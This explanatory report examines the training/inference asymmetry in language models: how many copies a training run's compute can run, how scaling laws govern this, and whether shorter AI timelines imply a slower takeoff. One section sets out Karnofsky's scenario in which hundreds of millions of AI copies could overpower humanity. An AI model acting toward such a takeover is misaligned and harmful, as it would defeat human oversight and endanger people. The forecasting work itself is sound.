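# Training data, the training/inference asymmetry and the speed of AI takeoff

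## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Training a large AI model keeps a large cluster of chips busy for months, but the finished model answers a question with a tiny fraction of that computation. Once training ends, the same chips can run a great many copies of the model at once. This imbalance is called the training/inference asymmetry, and it is measured by how much text the model could process, or how many copies of it could run, using the compute that trained it. Forecasters care about it because the copies might do AI research, and a larger workforce might improve AI faster.

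*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, links the asymmetry to when powerful AI arrives. By its reasoning, the asymmetry grows with the amount of data used in training, which grows with the money invested in training. If powerful AI arrives soon, the asymmetry will be smaller, so fewer AI researchers will be running at the start and AI should improve more slowly from there.

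The claim is a side remark in the post, one item in a list of points on which its author's views had changed "a bit". Most of the post is about what happens if companies spend more on training or if a pause delays better algorithms. In a footnote, the author says the remark is "NOT an argument for reducing timelines", only a reason for more optimism if timelines turn out to be short anyway. The author also concludes that shortening timelines by spending more would probably make the takeoff faster. The author spent 33 hours on the work and warns that it might be wrong in important ways.

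### Training a model and running it

A language model is essentially a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Text enters it as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. For each token, the computer makes one forward pass, in which it combines the text so far with the parameters to predict the next token. Ajeya Cotra (2020) explains in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that in a simple network each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass. A network with twice as many parameters therefore takes about twice as much computation to run. Each multiplication or addition counts as one FLOP (floating-point operation), the unit of computation for both training and running a model.

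Training is the process that sets the model's parameters. The computer makes forward passes over a huge body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Inference uses the finished model to make the same kind of forward passes without changing the parameters. One answer may take a few hundred or a few thousand passes, while training a large model takes trillions, which accounts for most of the difference in computation.

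A model's parameters only have to be found once. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Cotra wrote her report, describes training as turning computation and data into software that people would not know how to code directly. Like other software, a trained model can be copied at almost no cost. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman contrasted this with hardware, where the amount of money spent does matter. A lab can duplicate a model's file as often as it likes, but each running copy needs chips, and a lab that has just finished a big training run already has a lot of them.

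A scaling law describes how a model's errors shrink as its parameters, training data or training compute grow. Researchers fit the curve to measurements of smaller models and extend it to larger ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with a hundred times more compute could train a model a hundred times larger on the same text, a model of the same size on a hundred times more text, or something in between. *An illustrative model* assumes an even split, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, and attributes this split to scaling laws. If the training run takes as long as before, it needs a supercomputer a hundred times more powerful, which can then run ten times as many copies of the larger model as the old supercomputer could run of the smaller one.

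### Timelines and takeoff speed

Timelines are forecasts of how long it will take until AI can do nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI does most AI research. A forecast of one does not determine the other. A commenter on the forum post *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* illustrates this with two extreme but self-consistent forecasts, an explosive takeoff next week and a gradual one between 2150 and 2200.

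Timelines and takeoff speed may still be correlated, and the 2023 claim is about such a correlation. OpenAI had proposed one earlier that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company considered the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff, and said many of its people thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest. One reason it gave was that shorter timelines leave "less of a compute overhang", meaning less unused room for fast improvement. On this view, the longer AI takes to become able to make full use of the world's chips, the more chips there will be when it does. This argument is about the world's total supply of chips and doesn't depend on any premise about training data, so either it or the data argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

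"Slow takeoff" can mean a gradual rise in capability, but many readers have taken it to mean a late one. The LessWrong writer Raemon complains about this in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon traces the term's popularity to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and fairly long timelines, so people came to associate the two ideas. Raemon also suspects that a smooth takeoff would usually arrive earlier in calendar time, because AI tools would be speeding up AI development throughout.

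*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that Christiano calls a takeoff gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This test doesn't depend on dates, so a gradual takeoff could happen in the 2030s or in the 2090s. Tom Davidson, who built a much-used model of takeoff, considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer because progress can be both continuous and very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the same blog, compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, which also has no sudden steps.

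People who agree on the concept still measure takeoff speed differently. Davidson counts the years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. *An illustrative model* starts takeoff when AI can automate something like 90% of cognitive work, and defines its speed as the maximum rate of improvement after that. A world that took ten years to go from 20% to 100% and then improved very rapidly would have a slow takeoff by Davidson's measure and a fast one by the post's. The claim about training data concerns the period after AI has taken over most research, because the copies don't make up the workforce until then.

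### From biological anchors to a population of copies

The idea that a training cluster could run an enormous AI workforce is older than the 2023 post. Much of it goes back to Cotra's 2020 draft report on when a developer might be able to afford the computation needed to train a "transformative model". *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, defines a transformative model as one whose many copies, running together, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did.

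Cotra estimated the cost of running such a model from the computing power of the human brain. Her central figure was about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which the model processes as much as a person does in one second (for reading, three or four words). That is ten times her central estimate for the brain itself. For most of her scenarios she then obtained the training cost from this formula:

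training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute needed to run the model for one subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds must pass before one can tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. The remaining term, K × P^α, is the number of such horizons that training requires, and it rises with the parameter count P. Dividing training compute by F gives the ratio of training compute to running compute, H × K × P^α, which is also the amount of training data in subjective seconds. In Cotra's framework, the asymmetry is therefore the amount of training data, and model size affects it only because larger models need more data.

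In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of an AI could be run with the compute used to train it. He was arguing that AIs no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He supposed that human-level AI arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train and needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The training compute could then run the AI for 10^16 seconds, or "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He put that at 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and treated it as a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and research ways to run more copies per chip.

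The division is right, since 10^16 seconds is about 317 million years, but the input of 10^14 FLOP per second is less certain. Karnofsky describes it as about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, which is true of her estimate for the brain. Her estimate for the model is 10^16 FLOP per second, a hundred times his figure. At that rate, with the same 10^30 FLOP of training, the population would be about three million (own arithmetic). But a model that takes more compute to run would also need more training. Epoch AI gives about 10^32 FLOP as the centre of Cotra's short-horizon scenario, and dividing that by 10^16 gives 317 million again (own arithmetic).

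So his estimate still holds if the compute needed to run a model is corrected, provided that the training compute changes with it. It is far more sensitive to how much data a transformative model needs. Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, and considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. At her long-horizon centre of 10^37 FLOP, the same division gives about 30 trillion copies running for a year. At 10^28 FLOP, the median of a scenario in which AI learns about as efficiently as a growing child, it gives about 30,000 (own arithmetic in both cases). His figure of hundreds of millions lies in a range nine orders of magnitude wide, and most of that spread comes from the training requirement.

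Karnofsky also anticipated the 2023 claim in an aside, where he said he had picked a fairly early date and that a later one would only make the numbers larger. He reasoned that Cotra's more central assumptions imply both a later arrival date and a higher training cost. The general idea has since become common among developers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of instances of it, given the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. He expects each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, so one million of them would match 10 to 100 million workers at human speed (own arithmetic). That is not vastly below Karnofsky's figure, even though Amodei started from real chips and Karnofsky from a theory about brains.

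### The four links

The argument from short timelines to a slow takeoff needs four things to be true:

1. More training compute brings more training data.
2. More training data brings more copies.
3. More copies bring faster AI research.
4. Shorter timelines mean less training compute at takeoff.

Each of them can fail while the other three hold.

Training data grows with compute only as long as developers can find more useful text and choose to use their compute on it. Suppose the supply runs out and a developer uses ten times as much compute to train a model ten times larger on the same text. The cluster is ten times bigger, but each copy of the model also needs ten times as much compute to run, so the number of copies stays the same. The asymmetry would then stop growing, and AI that arrived later would bring no larger a workforce than AI that arrived earlier.

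The step from data to copies assumes that a copy needs a fixed number of tokens to do a given amount of useful work. But developers can also get better results by letting a model work longer on each problem or by having many instances work on it together. *An illustrative model* lists this as one way it may overstate the asymmetry. In its example, paying a thousand times more to run each AI researcher makes it possible to have 10 of them in 2029, a year before 10,000 could run in parallel. The training data could be nearly the same in both cases.

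Whether more copies speed up research depends on what limits it. Copies of one model are likely to share the same ideas and blind spots, and the post accounts for this only by assuming that a hundred times as many copies produce ten times as much research. AI research also requires chips. Shulman pointed out that a lab will use part of its compute to train larger AIs instead of running more copies of the one it has. Chips that are busy with experiments can't run copies either. If experiments are what limits research, ten times as many copies could make little difference to a lab's rate of progress.

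The post defends the link between timelines and training compute least, and that link depends on *why* AI arrives early. If powerful AI needs less computation than people expected, it arrives early and from a smaller training run, so the link holds. Karnofsky's aside about later dates rests on the same pattern. But AI may also arrive early because companies increased spending faster. In that case, the training run at takeoff is at least as large as it would have been later, because algorithms have had less time to improve and more computation has to make up the difference. The pattern can also fail when AI arrives late. If spending stalls while algorithms keep improving, takeoff may come decades from now with a smaller training run than an earlier takeoff would have needed.

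## Calculating how many copies a training run can pay for

Going from training data to a number of copies takes only a short calculation. Running a model costs about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters it uses for each token. Training costs about three times as much per token. After each forward pass, the computer works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, a step known as backpropagation. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, a 2023 LessWrong post by an employee of Open Philanthropy, puts the cost of this step at about twice that of the forward pass. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP, and afterwards the same compute could process this many tokens:

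6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

Model size cancels out, so a model trained on one trillion tokens can process about three trillion more with the compute used to train it, whether it has seven billion parameters or seven hundred billion. Cotra's framework gave the same result, apart from the factor of 3.

Counting copies takes two more numbers, the training time T in seconds and the speed s at which each copy works, in tokens per second. A cluster that finishes the training in time T performs 6ND/T FLOP per second, and each copy uses 2Ns FLOP per second, so the cluster can run

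copies = 3D ÷ (T × s)

### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4

The table below applies this formula to six models, assuming 100 days of training and a speed of 50 tokens per second for each. The real training times differed, but the table uses a common value so that only the amount of training data varies. Someone reading 300 words a minute reads almost 7 tokens per second, so each copy works at seven or eight times that speed (own arithmetic).

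Epoch AI lists the amount of training data, model size and training compute for DeepMind's Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the amount of training data and model size for two newer models, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 0.3 trillion tokens. The numbers of copies are this report's own calculations, as are the training compute figures for GPT-3 and the two V4 models.

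| Model | Training tokens (D) | Active parameters (N) | Training FLOP | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 175 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 2,100 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 9,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 108,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 37 billion | 3.4 × 10^24 | 103,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 222,000 |
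| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 229,000 |

Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times the compute of DeepSeek-V3 to train and ended up with nearly the same asymmetry, because Meta used the extra compute for a larger model rather than more text. V4-Pro took almost four times the training compute of V4-Flash, but that compute could run only 3% more copies of the trained model. V4-Flash took a fifteenth of Llama's training compute, yet its training compute could run twice as many copies as Llama's could. So to predict the asymmetry from a forecast of training compute, you also need to know how developers will divide that compute between model size and data.

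V4-Pro took about 31 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. Splitting that increase evenly between parameters and text would have multiplied the number of copies by between five and six, but the number rose about 110-fold (own arithmetic) because developers moved towards far more text per parameter. These figures count only pre-training, not the later stages in which developers train a model to reason and follow instructions.

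They are also far below Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. Llama 3.1 405B's asymmetry of 47 trillion tokens is about 35 trillion words, which would take about 10^13 seconds, or 320,000 years, to read at three or four words per second. Karnofsky's example uses 10^16 seconds, a thousand times as many (own arithmetic).

### Two ratios that people confuse with the asymmetry

Tokens per parameter, D/N, describes how a developer trained a model, but it does not measure how many copies the training compute could run. Chinchilla's value of 20 became the usual rule for compute-optimal training, and a much higher value means that the developer overtrained a small model to make it cheap to run. Epoch AI lists the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 as trained on the same 2 trillion tokens. The small one got 286 tokens per parameter and the large one 29, but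 their training/inference asymmetry is identical. Llama 3.1 405B got only 39 tokens per parameter, a seventh of the small Llama 2's figure, but its training compute could run almost eight times as many copies (own arithmetic).

D and D/N are easy to confuse because they rise together when compute is fixed. A developer who halves the model's size can train it on twice as much text, which doubles D and quadruples D/N.

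The asymmetry is different from the ratio of a company's yearly spending on training to its spending on inference, which depends on how many people use the model. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil 2025) says that the total cost of running models has grown to levels comparable to the initial cost of training them, and sometimes exceeds it. A commenter under *Before smart AI* quotes an Epoch AI analysis that concludes labs should spend similar amounts on each if they can trade one kind of compute for the other. Neither finding means that the asymmetry has shrunk to one, because a company's spending on the two is equal once its model has processed about 3D tokens.

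DeepSeek's service shows how quickly that can happen. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (Analytics Vidhya, 2025) reports that the service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in one day. It had already stored the results for 342 billion of the input tokens, so 434 billion tokens, input and output combined, needed fresh computation. At that rate, the service would process 44 trillion tokens, the size of V3's asymmetry, in a little over 100 days (own arithmetic). With a tenth of the customers, it would take about three years, though the asymmetry would be the same.

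### An estimate from 2023

*Before smart AI* used the same reasoning to ask how many AIs the whole world could run. The post put the world's stock of AI chips at 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second and supposed that a quarter of it trained a single model for a year. It used Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, and it counted 4 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of 2. The calculation then goes as follows:

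1. At 10^21 FLOP per second, a year of 3 × 10^7 seconds provides 3 × 10^28 FLOP.
2. Training costs 3 × 4N × 20N, or 240N². The budget therefore pays for about 11 trillion parameters and 220 trillion tokens of text.
3. Running the model costs 4N, or about 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP per token. The same chips can then process about 23 million tokens per second.

At 50 tokens per second for each copy, that makes 460,000 copies, which *Before smart AI* rounds to 500,000.

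With the usual 2 FLOP per parameter, the answer is about 31 million tokens per second. The reason is easiest to see if the three steps are written as one formula, with m for tokens per parameter, C for the speed of the cluster and k for the FLOP per parameter per token:

tokens per second = √(3mC ÷ kT)

Doubling k divides the result by √2 (about 1.4), which explains nearly all of the difference. The rest comes from rounding and from a calendar year being slightly longer than 3 × 10^7 seconds (own arithmetic).

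The post doubled k because it expected chips to achieve only half of their maximum speed. If a model's training data is already known, this makes no difference, because idle chips slow down training and running alike and the factor cancels. Here it matters because slower chips mean a smaller model and less data to train it on. Twenty-three million is the right answer if 10^21 is the chips' maximum speed, which is how the post uses it, and 31 million is right if it is the arithmetic they really get done. (The post's last line also has a slip. It shows 1.6 × 10^13 parameters, which is the result for k = 2, but 23 million follows from the 1.1 × 10^13 of the line before.)

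The post treats its result as a rough lower bound for the world, since a smaller training run would leave more chips free to run copies. It warns in a footnote that many of the world's chips have too little memory to run such a large model efficiently. Memory is the source of most of the errors in the 3D formula.

### Memory bandwidth

The claim about short timelines compares an early takeoff with a late one, so an error that changed every count by the same factor would barely affect it. If every count were three times too high, the later workforce would still be larger than the earlier one by the same proportion. The important errors are those that differ between models or change over the years.

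To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory as well as do arithmetic with them. Erdil's simplest model covers a single chip running a short conversation, and gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

- p × N ÷ B, the time to read the parameters
- 2 × N × b ÷ C, the time to do the arithmetic

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the memory bandwidth (how many bytes the chip can read per second), C is the chip's arithmetic speed, and b is the number of copies it serves at once. All b copies share one reading of the parameters, so each additional copy adds almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) puts that point at about 295 copies for Nvidia's H100 chip. With only one copy running, the chip uses about 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity.

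Training avoids this difficulty because the computer already has the whole text and can process many tokens in parallel. The same is true when a finished model reads a prompt. The 3D formula should therefore work better for reading than for writing, and measurements support this. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, a group that develops open-source serving software, describes running DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s, with separate machines for reading and writing. Each eight-chip machine read 52,300 tokens per second or wrote 22,300. At 74 billion FLOP per token, reading used about 49% of the chips' maximum speed for 16-bit arithmetic and writing used about 21%. DeepSeek's *Open Infra Index* reports 14,800 written tokens per second per machine on the company's own hardware, or about 14% of maximum speed. If training runs at 40%, the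 formula's estimate is about right for reading and two to three times too high for writing (own arithmetic).

Those figures are for fairly slow copies, though. DeepSeek's service generated only 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya, while the table assumes 50. To make each copy faster, an operator has to run fewer copies at a time or spread the model over more chips. For models that use all their parameters on every token, Erdil calculates that the fastest possible service costs about three times as much as the arithmetic alone, assuming unlimited network bandwidth.

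Real machines can do much worse. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports tests of a reasoning model built on V3, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. An H100 processed 74 tokens per second in total when each user got 50 tokens per second, and 1,376 at the best setting. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 for the H200, which does arithmetic no faster but has more memory and higher bandwidth. A chip running at 40% of its 16-bit maximum would process about 5,300. The formula's estimate is therefore about 5 times too high for the H200 and about 70 times too high for the H100 (own arithmetic), even though the model and its training data are the same.

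Software can change the result just as much. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in serving performance within 26 days on some hardware. A count based on measurements from the week of a model's release could therefore be far too low.

Anyone who knows a model's active parameters can check for this error by dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by 2N and comparing the result with the tokens per second it actually produces. If total output rises when each copy runs more slowly, memory is the likely cause of the shortfall. Outsiders can run a rougher test using prices. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that rate, the arithmetic for a million tokens of Llama 3 70B would cost about 8 cents (own arithmetic). The fastest ordinary provider in 2024 charged 90 cents, and he estimates that markup accounted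 for less than a factor of 2.

### Long contexts

A running model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. Copies can share each read of the parameters from memory, but each copy's KV cache has to be read separately. One H100 has 80 GB of memory. Singh calculates that Llama 3 70B's parameters take up 140 GB and that a single text of 128,000 tokens adds another 42 GB.

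A machine with eight H100s could hold the parameters and 11 such texts. Reading all of that from memory for each new token limits every copy to about 45 tokens per second. For the same machine running at 40% of its maximum speed, the 3D formula gives about 500 copies at that rate (own arithmetic), which is more than 40 times too many for this model and this length of text.

Newer designs need a much smaller cache. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 stores 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B. The two models have nearly equal asymmetry in the table, but they would support very different numbers of copies on long tasks. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2.

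The rule of 2N FLOP per token also underestimates the arithmetic for very long texts, because the model has to compare each new token with earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, although V4-Pro uses more parameters. If V3.2 has the same 37 billion active parameters as V3, it must need at least five times 2N at that length (own arithmetic).

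One can detect the error by running the same model on short and long texts. The 3D formula gives the same number of copies for both, so any drop comes from the longer context. This correction may well grow over time, because copies doing AI research would have to keep track of long experiments and large bodies of code. The table's figures fit best for copies that answer short questions.

### Mixture-of-experts models

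DeepSeek's models and many other recent ones have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters but does arithmetic with only 37 billion of them for each token. The chips must still hold all 670 billion in memory, since the next token may need different experts. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, notes that V3 needs nearly twice as much memory as GPT-3, even though it stores each parameter in half the space. V3 does about a fifth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3 (own calculation).

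All the copies running on a group of chips share one set of parameters in memory, so a large cluster has room for the parameters. But it has to run many more copies at once to keep the chips busy while they read them. Each token uses only about an eighteenth of V3's parameters, so around 18 times as many copies are needed. The number for each set of parameters rises from 295 to about 5,300, and for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, to almost 10,000 (own arithmetic).

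This error occurs mainly with small clusters. At one byte per parameter, V3 does not fit in the 640 GB of memory on a machine with eight H100s. A developer with one such machine therefore cannot run the model from the chips' memory, although the formula implies that it could run hundreds of copies. In a cluster large enough to train the model, the operator can spread the experts over dozens of chips, as LMSYS did.

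### Lower precision and distillation

The formula's estimate is too low partly because developers often store a finished model's parameters with fewer digits than they used in training. They can do this because rounding causes fewer problems when running a model than when training it. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory that the parameters need. On the H800, a Chinese-market version of the H100, it also doubles the arithmetic speed, from 989 to 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, according to LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025). Developers who train a model at 16 bits and run it at 8 could therefore run up to twice as many copies.

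The gain is smaller if the training already used low precision, as much of V3's did. V4 stores most of its parameters in 4 bits, but on existing chips this saves only memory. The company expects that future hardware could do the arithmetic a third more efficiently. Comparing the number of bits used in training with the number used afterwards is enough to show whether a count needs this correction. Lowering precision can't keep adding copies for long, because there are only so many bits to remove.

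Distillation can have a larger effect. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and then runs the small one. N no longer cancels, because training compute depends on the large model's size and running compute depends on the small model's. The compute used to train the large model would be enough for the small one to process 3D tokens multiplied by the ratio of the large model's size to the small model's. If the small model has a tenth of the parameters and can do the same work, the same compute can run ten times as many copies.

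It is hard to say how often a smaller, distilled model can do the same work as a larger one. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, a ninth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion, and thinks it likely that OpenAI distilled it from a larger model. But he warns that the estimate could be off by a factor of 2, and he credits other causes too, including overtraining, so distillation explains only part of the reduction. DeepSeek has published the sizes of its V4 models, so they can be compared more directly. V4-Pro's training compute would be enough to run about 860,000 copies of V4-Flash, almost four times as many as of V4-Pro itself (own arithmetic). In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Flash matched V4-Pro on several agent benchmarks but did worse on knowledge and on the most complex tasks. Distillation doesn't always produce a smaller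 model. DeepSeek also used it to combine several specialised models into one.

Companies rarely announce that they have replaced a model with a smaller one, but outsiders can tell from the new model's speed and price. Erdil inferred GPT-4o's size from its speed of 100 to 150 tokens per second and its price of $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4.

### Training time

The number of copies depends on how long the training took, though the figure of 3D tokens doesn't. Llama 3.1 405B's training data gives 108,000 copies for a run of 100 days. If Meta had done the same training in 30 days, it would have needed a cluster more than three times as large, which could run about 360,000 copies. A cluster that took a year would run about 30,000 (own arithmetic). If two forecasters agree on the asymmetry in tokens but not on the number of copies, they have probably assumed different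 training times or different speeds for each copy.

*The longest training run*, a study cited in *Before smart AI*, concludes that training runs are unlikely to last more than 14 or 15 months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and overtake them. Up to that limit, longer training can offset the effect of more data on the number of copies. A developer who trains on three times as much text for three times as long uses the same size of cluster, which can run exactly as many copies as before.

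## Projecting training data from training compute

The compute that trained a model can later process 3D tokens, so anyone who wants to forecast the asymmetry has to forecast D. Most forecasts are about training compute, C, instead. Getting from C to D takes an assumption about k, the number of tokens per parameter. A model trained with k tokens per parameter has D/k parameters, which turns C = 6ND into C = 6D²/k. Solving for D gives

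D = √(kC ÷ 6)

For Chinchilla, k was 20 and C was 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the amount DeepMind used.

If k stays constant, a hundred times more compute brings ten times more data. But k may change as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that data should grow only as C^0.27. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) put the exponent at about 0.5, which amounts to a constant k. The table shows what a hundredfold increase in compute does under these two rules and two others (own arithmetic).

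| Rule | Training data | Model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (exponent 0.27) | 3.5 times | 29 times | 0.12 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues (exponent 0.5) | 10 times | 10 times | no change |
| k rises tenfold | 32 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Data held fixed | no change | 100 times | 0.01 times |

If training time and the speed of each copy stay the same, the number of copies grows by the same factor as the data. So of two people who agree on future training compute, one could expect 32 times as many copies as today while the other expects no increase. *An illustrative model* used the even split in the second row.

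### Two measurements of the exponent

Both groups measured how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. Kaplan's group, mostly at OpenAI, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Larger models learned more from each token. The group concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little text and stop long before the models had learned all they could from it. Other developers followed this advice. By early 2022, the largest models had between 137 and 530 billion parameters, but most were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

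Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and estimated the exponent in three ways:

- They trained models of various sizes for four different lengths of time each and found which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. This gave a data exponent of 0.50.
- They chose nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes, with less text for the larger ones. Loss was highest for the smallest and largest models, and the lowest point in between marked the best size. This gave 0.51.
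- They fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs together, which gave 0.54.

The formula was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from having too little data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. This is worth doing until the two effects on the loss cancel, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Combining that condition with C = 6ND gives

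D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent is 0.5. If β is larger, the gains from extra data shrink faster than the gains from extra parameters, so data should grow more slowly than model size.

The group then tested its result by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. This was the only such comparison at large scale, and none of the runs behind the scaling law went through the training text more than once.

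### Why the first exponent was too low

Hoffmann's group blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it during a warmup period and then lower it gradually. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of length.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the 2020 method, then corrected one choice at a time. On a dataset of web pages, the data exponent started at 0.17, compared with Kaplan's direct measurement of 0.12, which became 0.27 after an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text processed between updates). Counting the arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the exponent to 0.29, and shortening the warmup for small models raised it to 0.40.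 Matching the later decline in the learning rate to each run, as Hoffmann's group had recommended, raised it only to 0.43. Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size brought it to 0.50, without any decline in the learning rate.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the gap to how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each possible token. Embeddings make up much of a small model but very little of a large one, so leaving them out distorts a trend measured on small models. When Pearce and Song applied Kaplan's count to Chinchilla's formula at small model sizes, they got model-size exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

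The 2022 paper also contained a mistake. Its fitting software stopped too early, so the published loss formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla was trained with 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and refitted the formula. They got about 20 tokens per parameter and a data exponent of 0.49, with a standard error of 0.02. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were also ambiguous by up to 15%, but all three readings of them gave a ratio of about 20.

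These corrections matter little for the asymmetry. With 100 times more compute, training data grows 9.5 times with an exponent of 0.49 and 12 times with an exponent of 0.54 (own arithmetic). With Kaplan's exponent, it grows 3.5 times.

### Scaling laws from 2025 and 2026

Hoffmann's group studied dense models, which use every parameter for every token, rather than mixture-of-experts models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds on the same text and found data exponents of 0.49 for mixture-of-experts models and 0.46 for dense ones. The best mixture-of-experts model also did less arithmetic per token and trained on more text than the best dense model. At 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the largest budget they tested, their formulas imply about 1.6 times as much (own arithmetic).

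*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) derives a formula that includes the number of experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that the formula implies that, at a fixed amount of compute, adding experts increases the best amount of data and reduces the best number of active parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, reports that the best share of active parameters shrinks as models get larger. If developers keep building larger models with a smaller active share, data could grow somewhat faster than the exponent of 0.49 suggests, because Tian's group kept the active share constant.

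Researchers still disagree about whether the best number of tokens per parameter is really constant. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, argue that Chinchilla's formula goes wrong because it treats the effects of size and data as independent. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^q + E

The best split of compute still depends on α and β in the same way, but the fitted values of α and β change. On a set of 404 runs called Farseer, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows, so the data exponent is 0.43 to 0.45. On Meta's own 134 runs, the ratio rises and the exponent is 0.54 (own arithmetic from their fits). *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also uses the Farseer runs but argues for a constant ratio and an exponent of 0.5.

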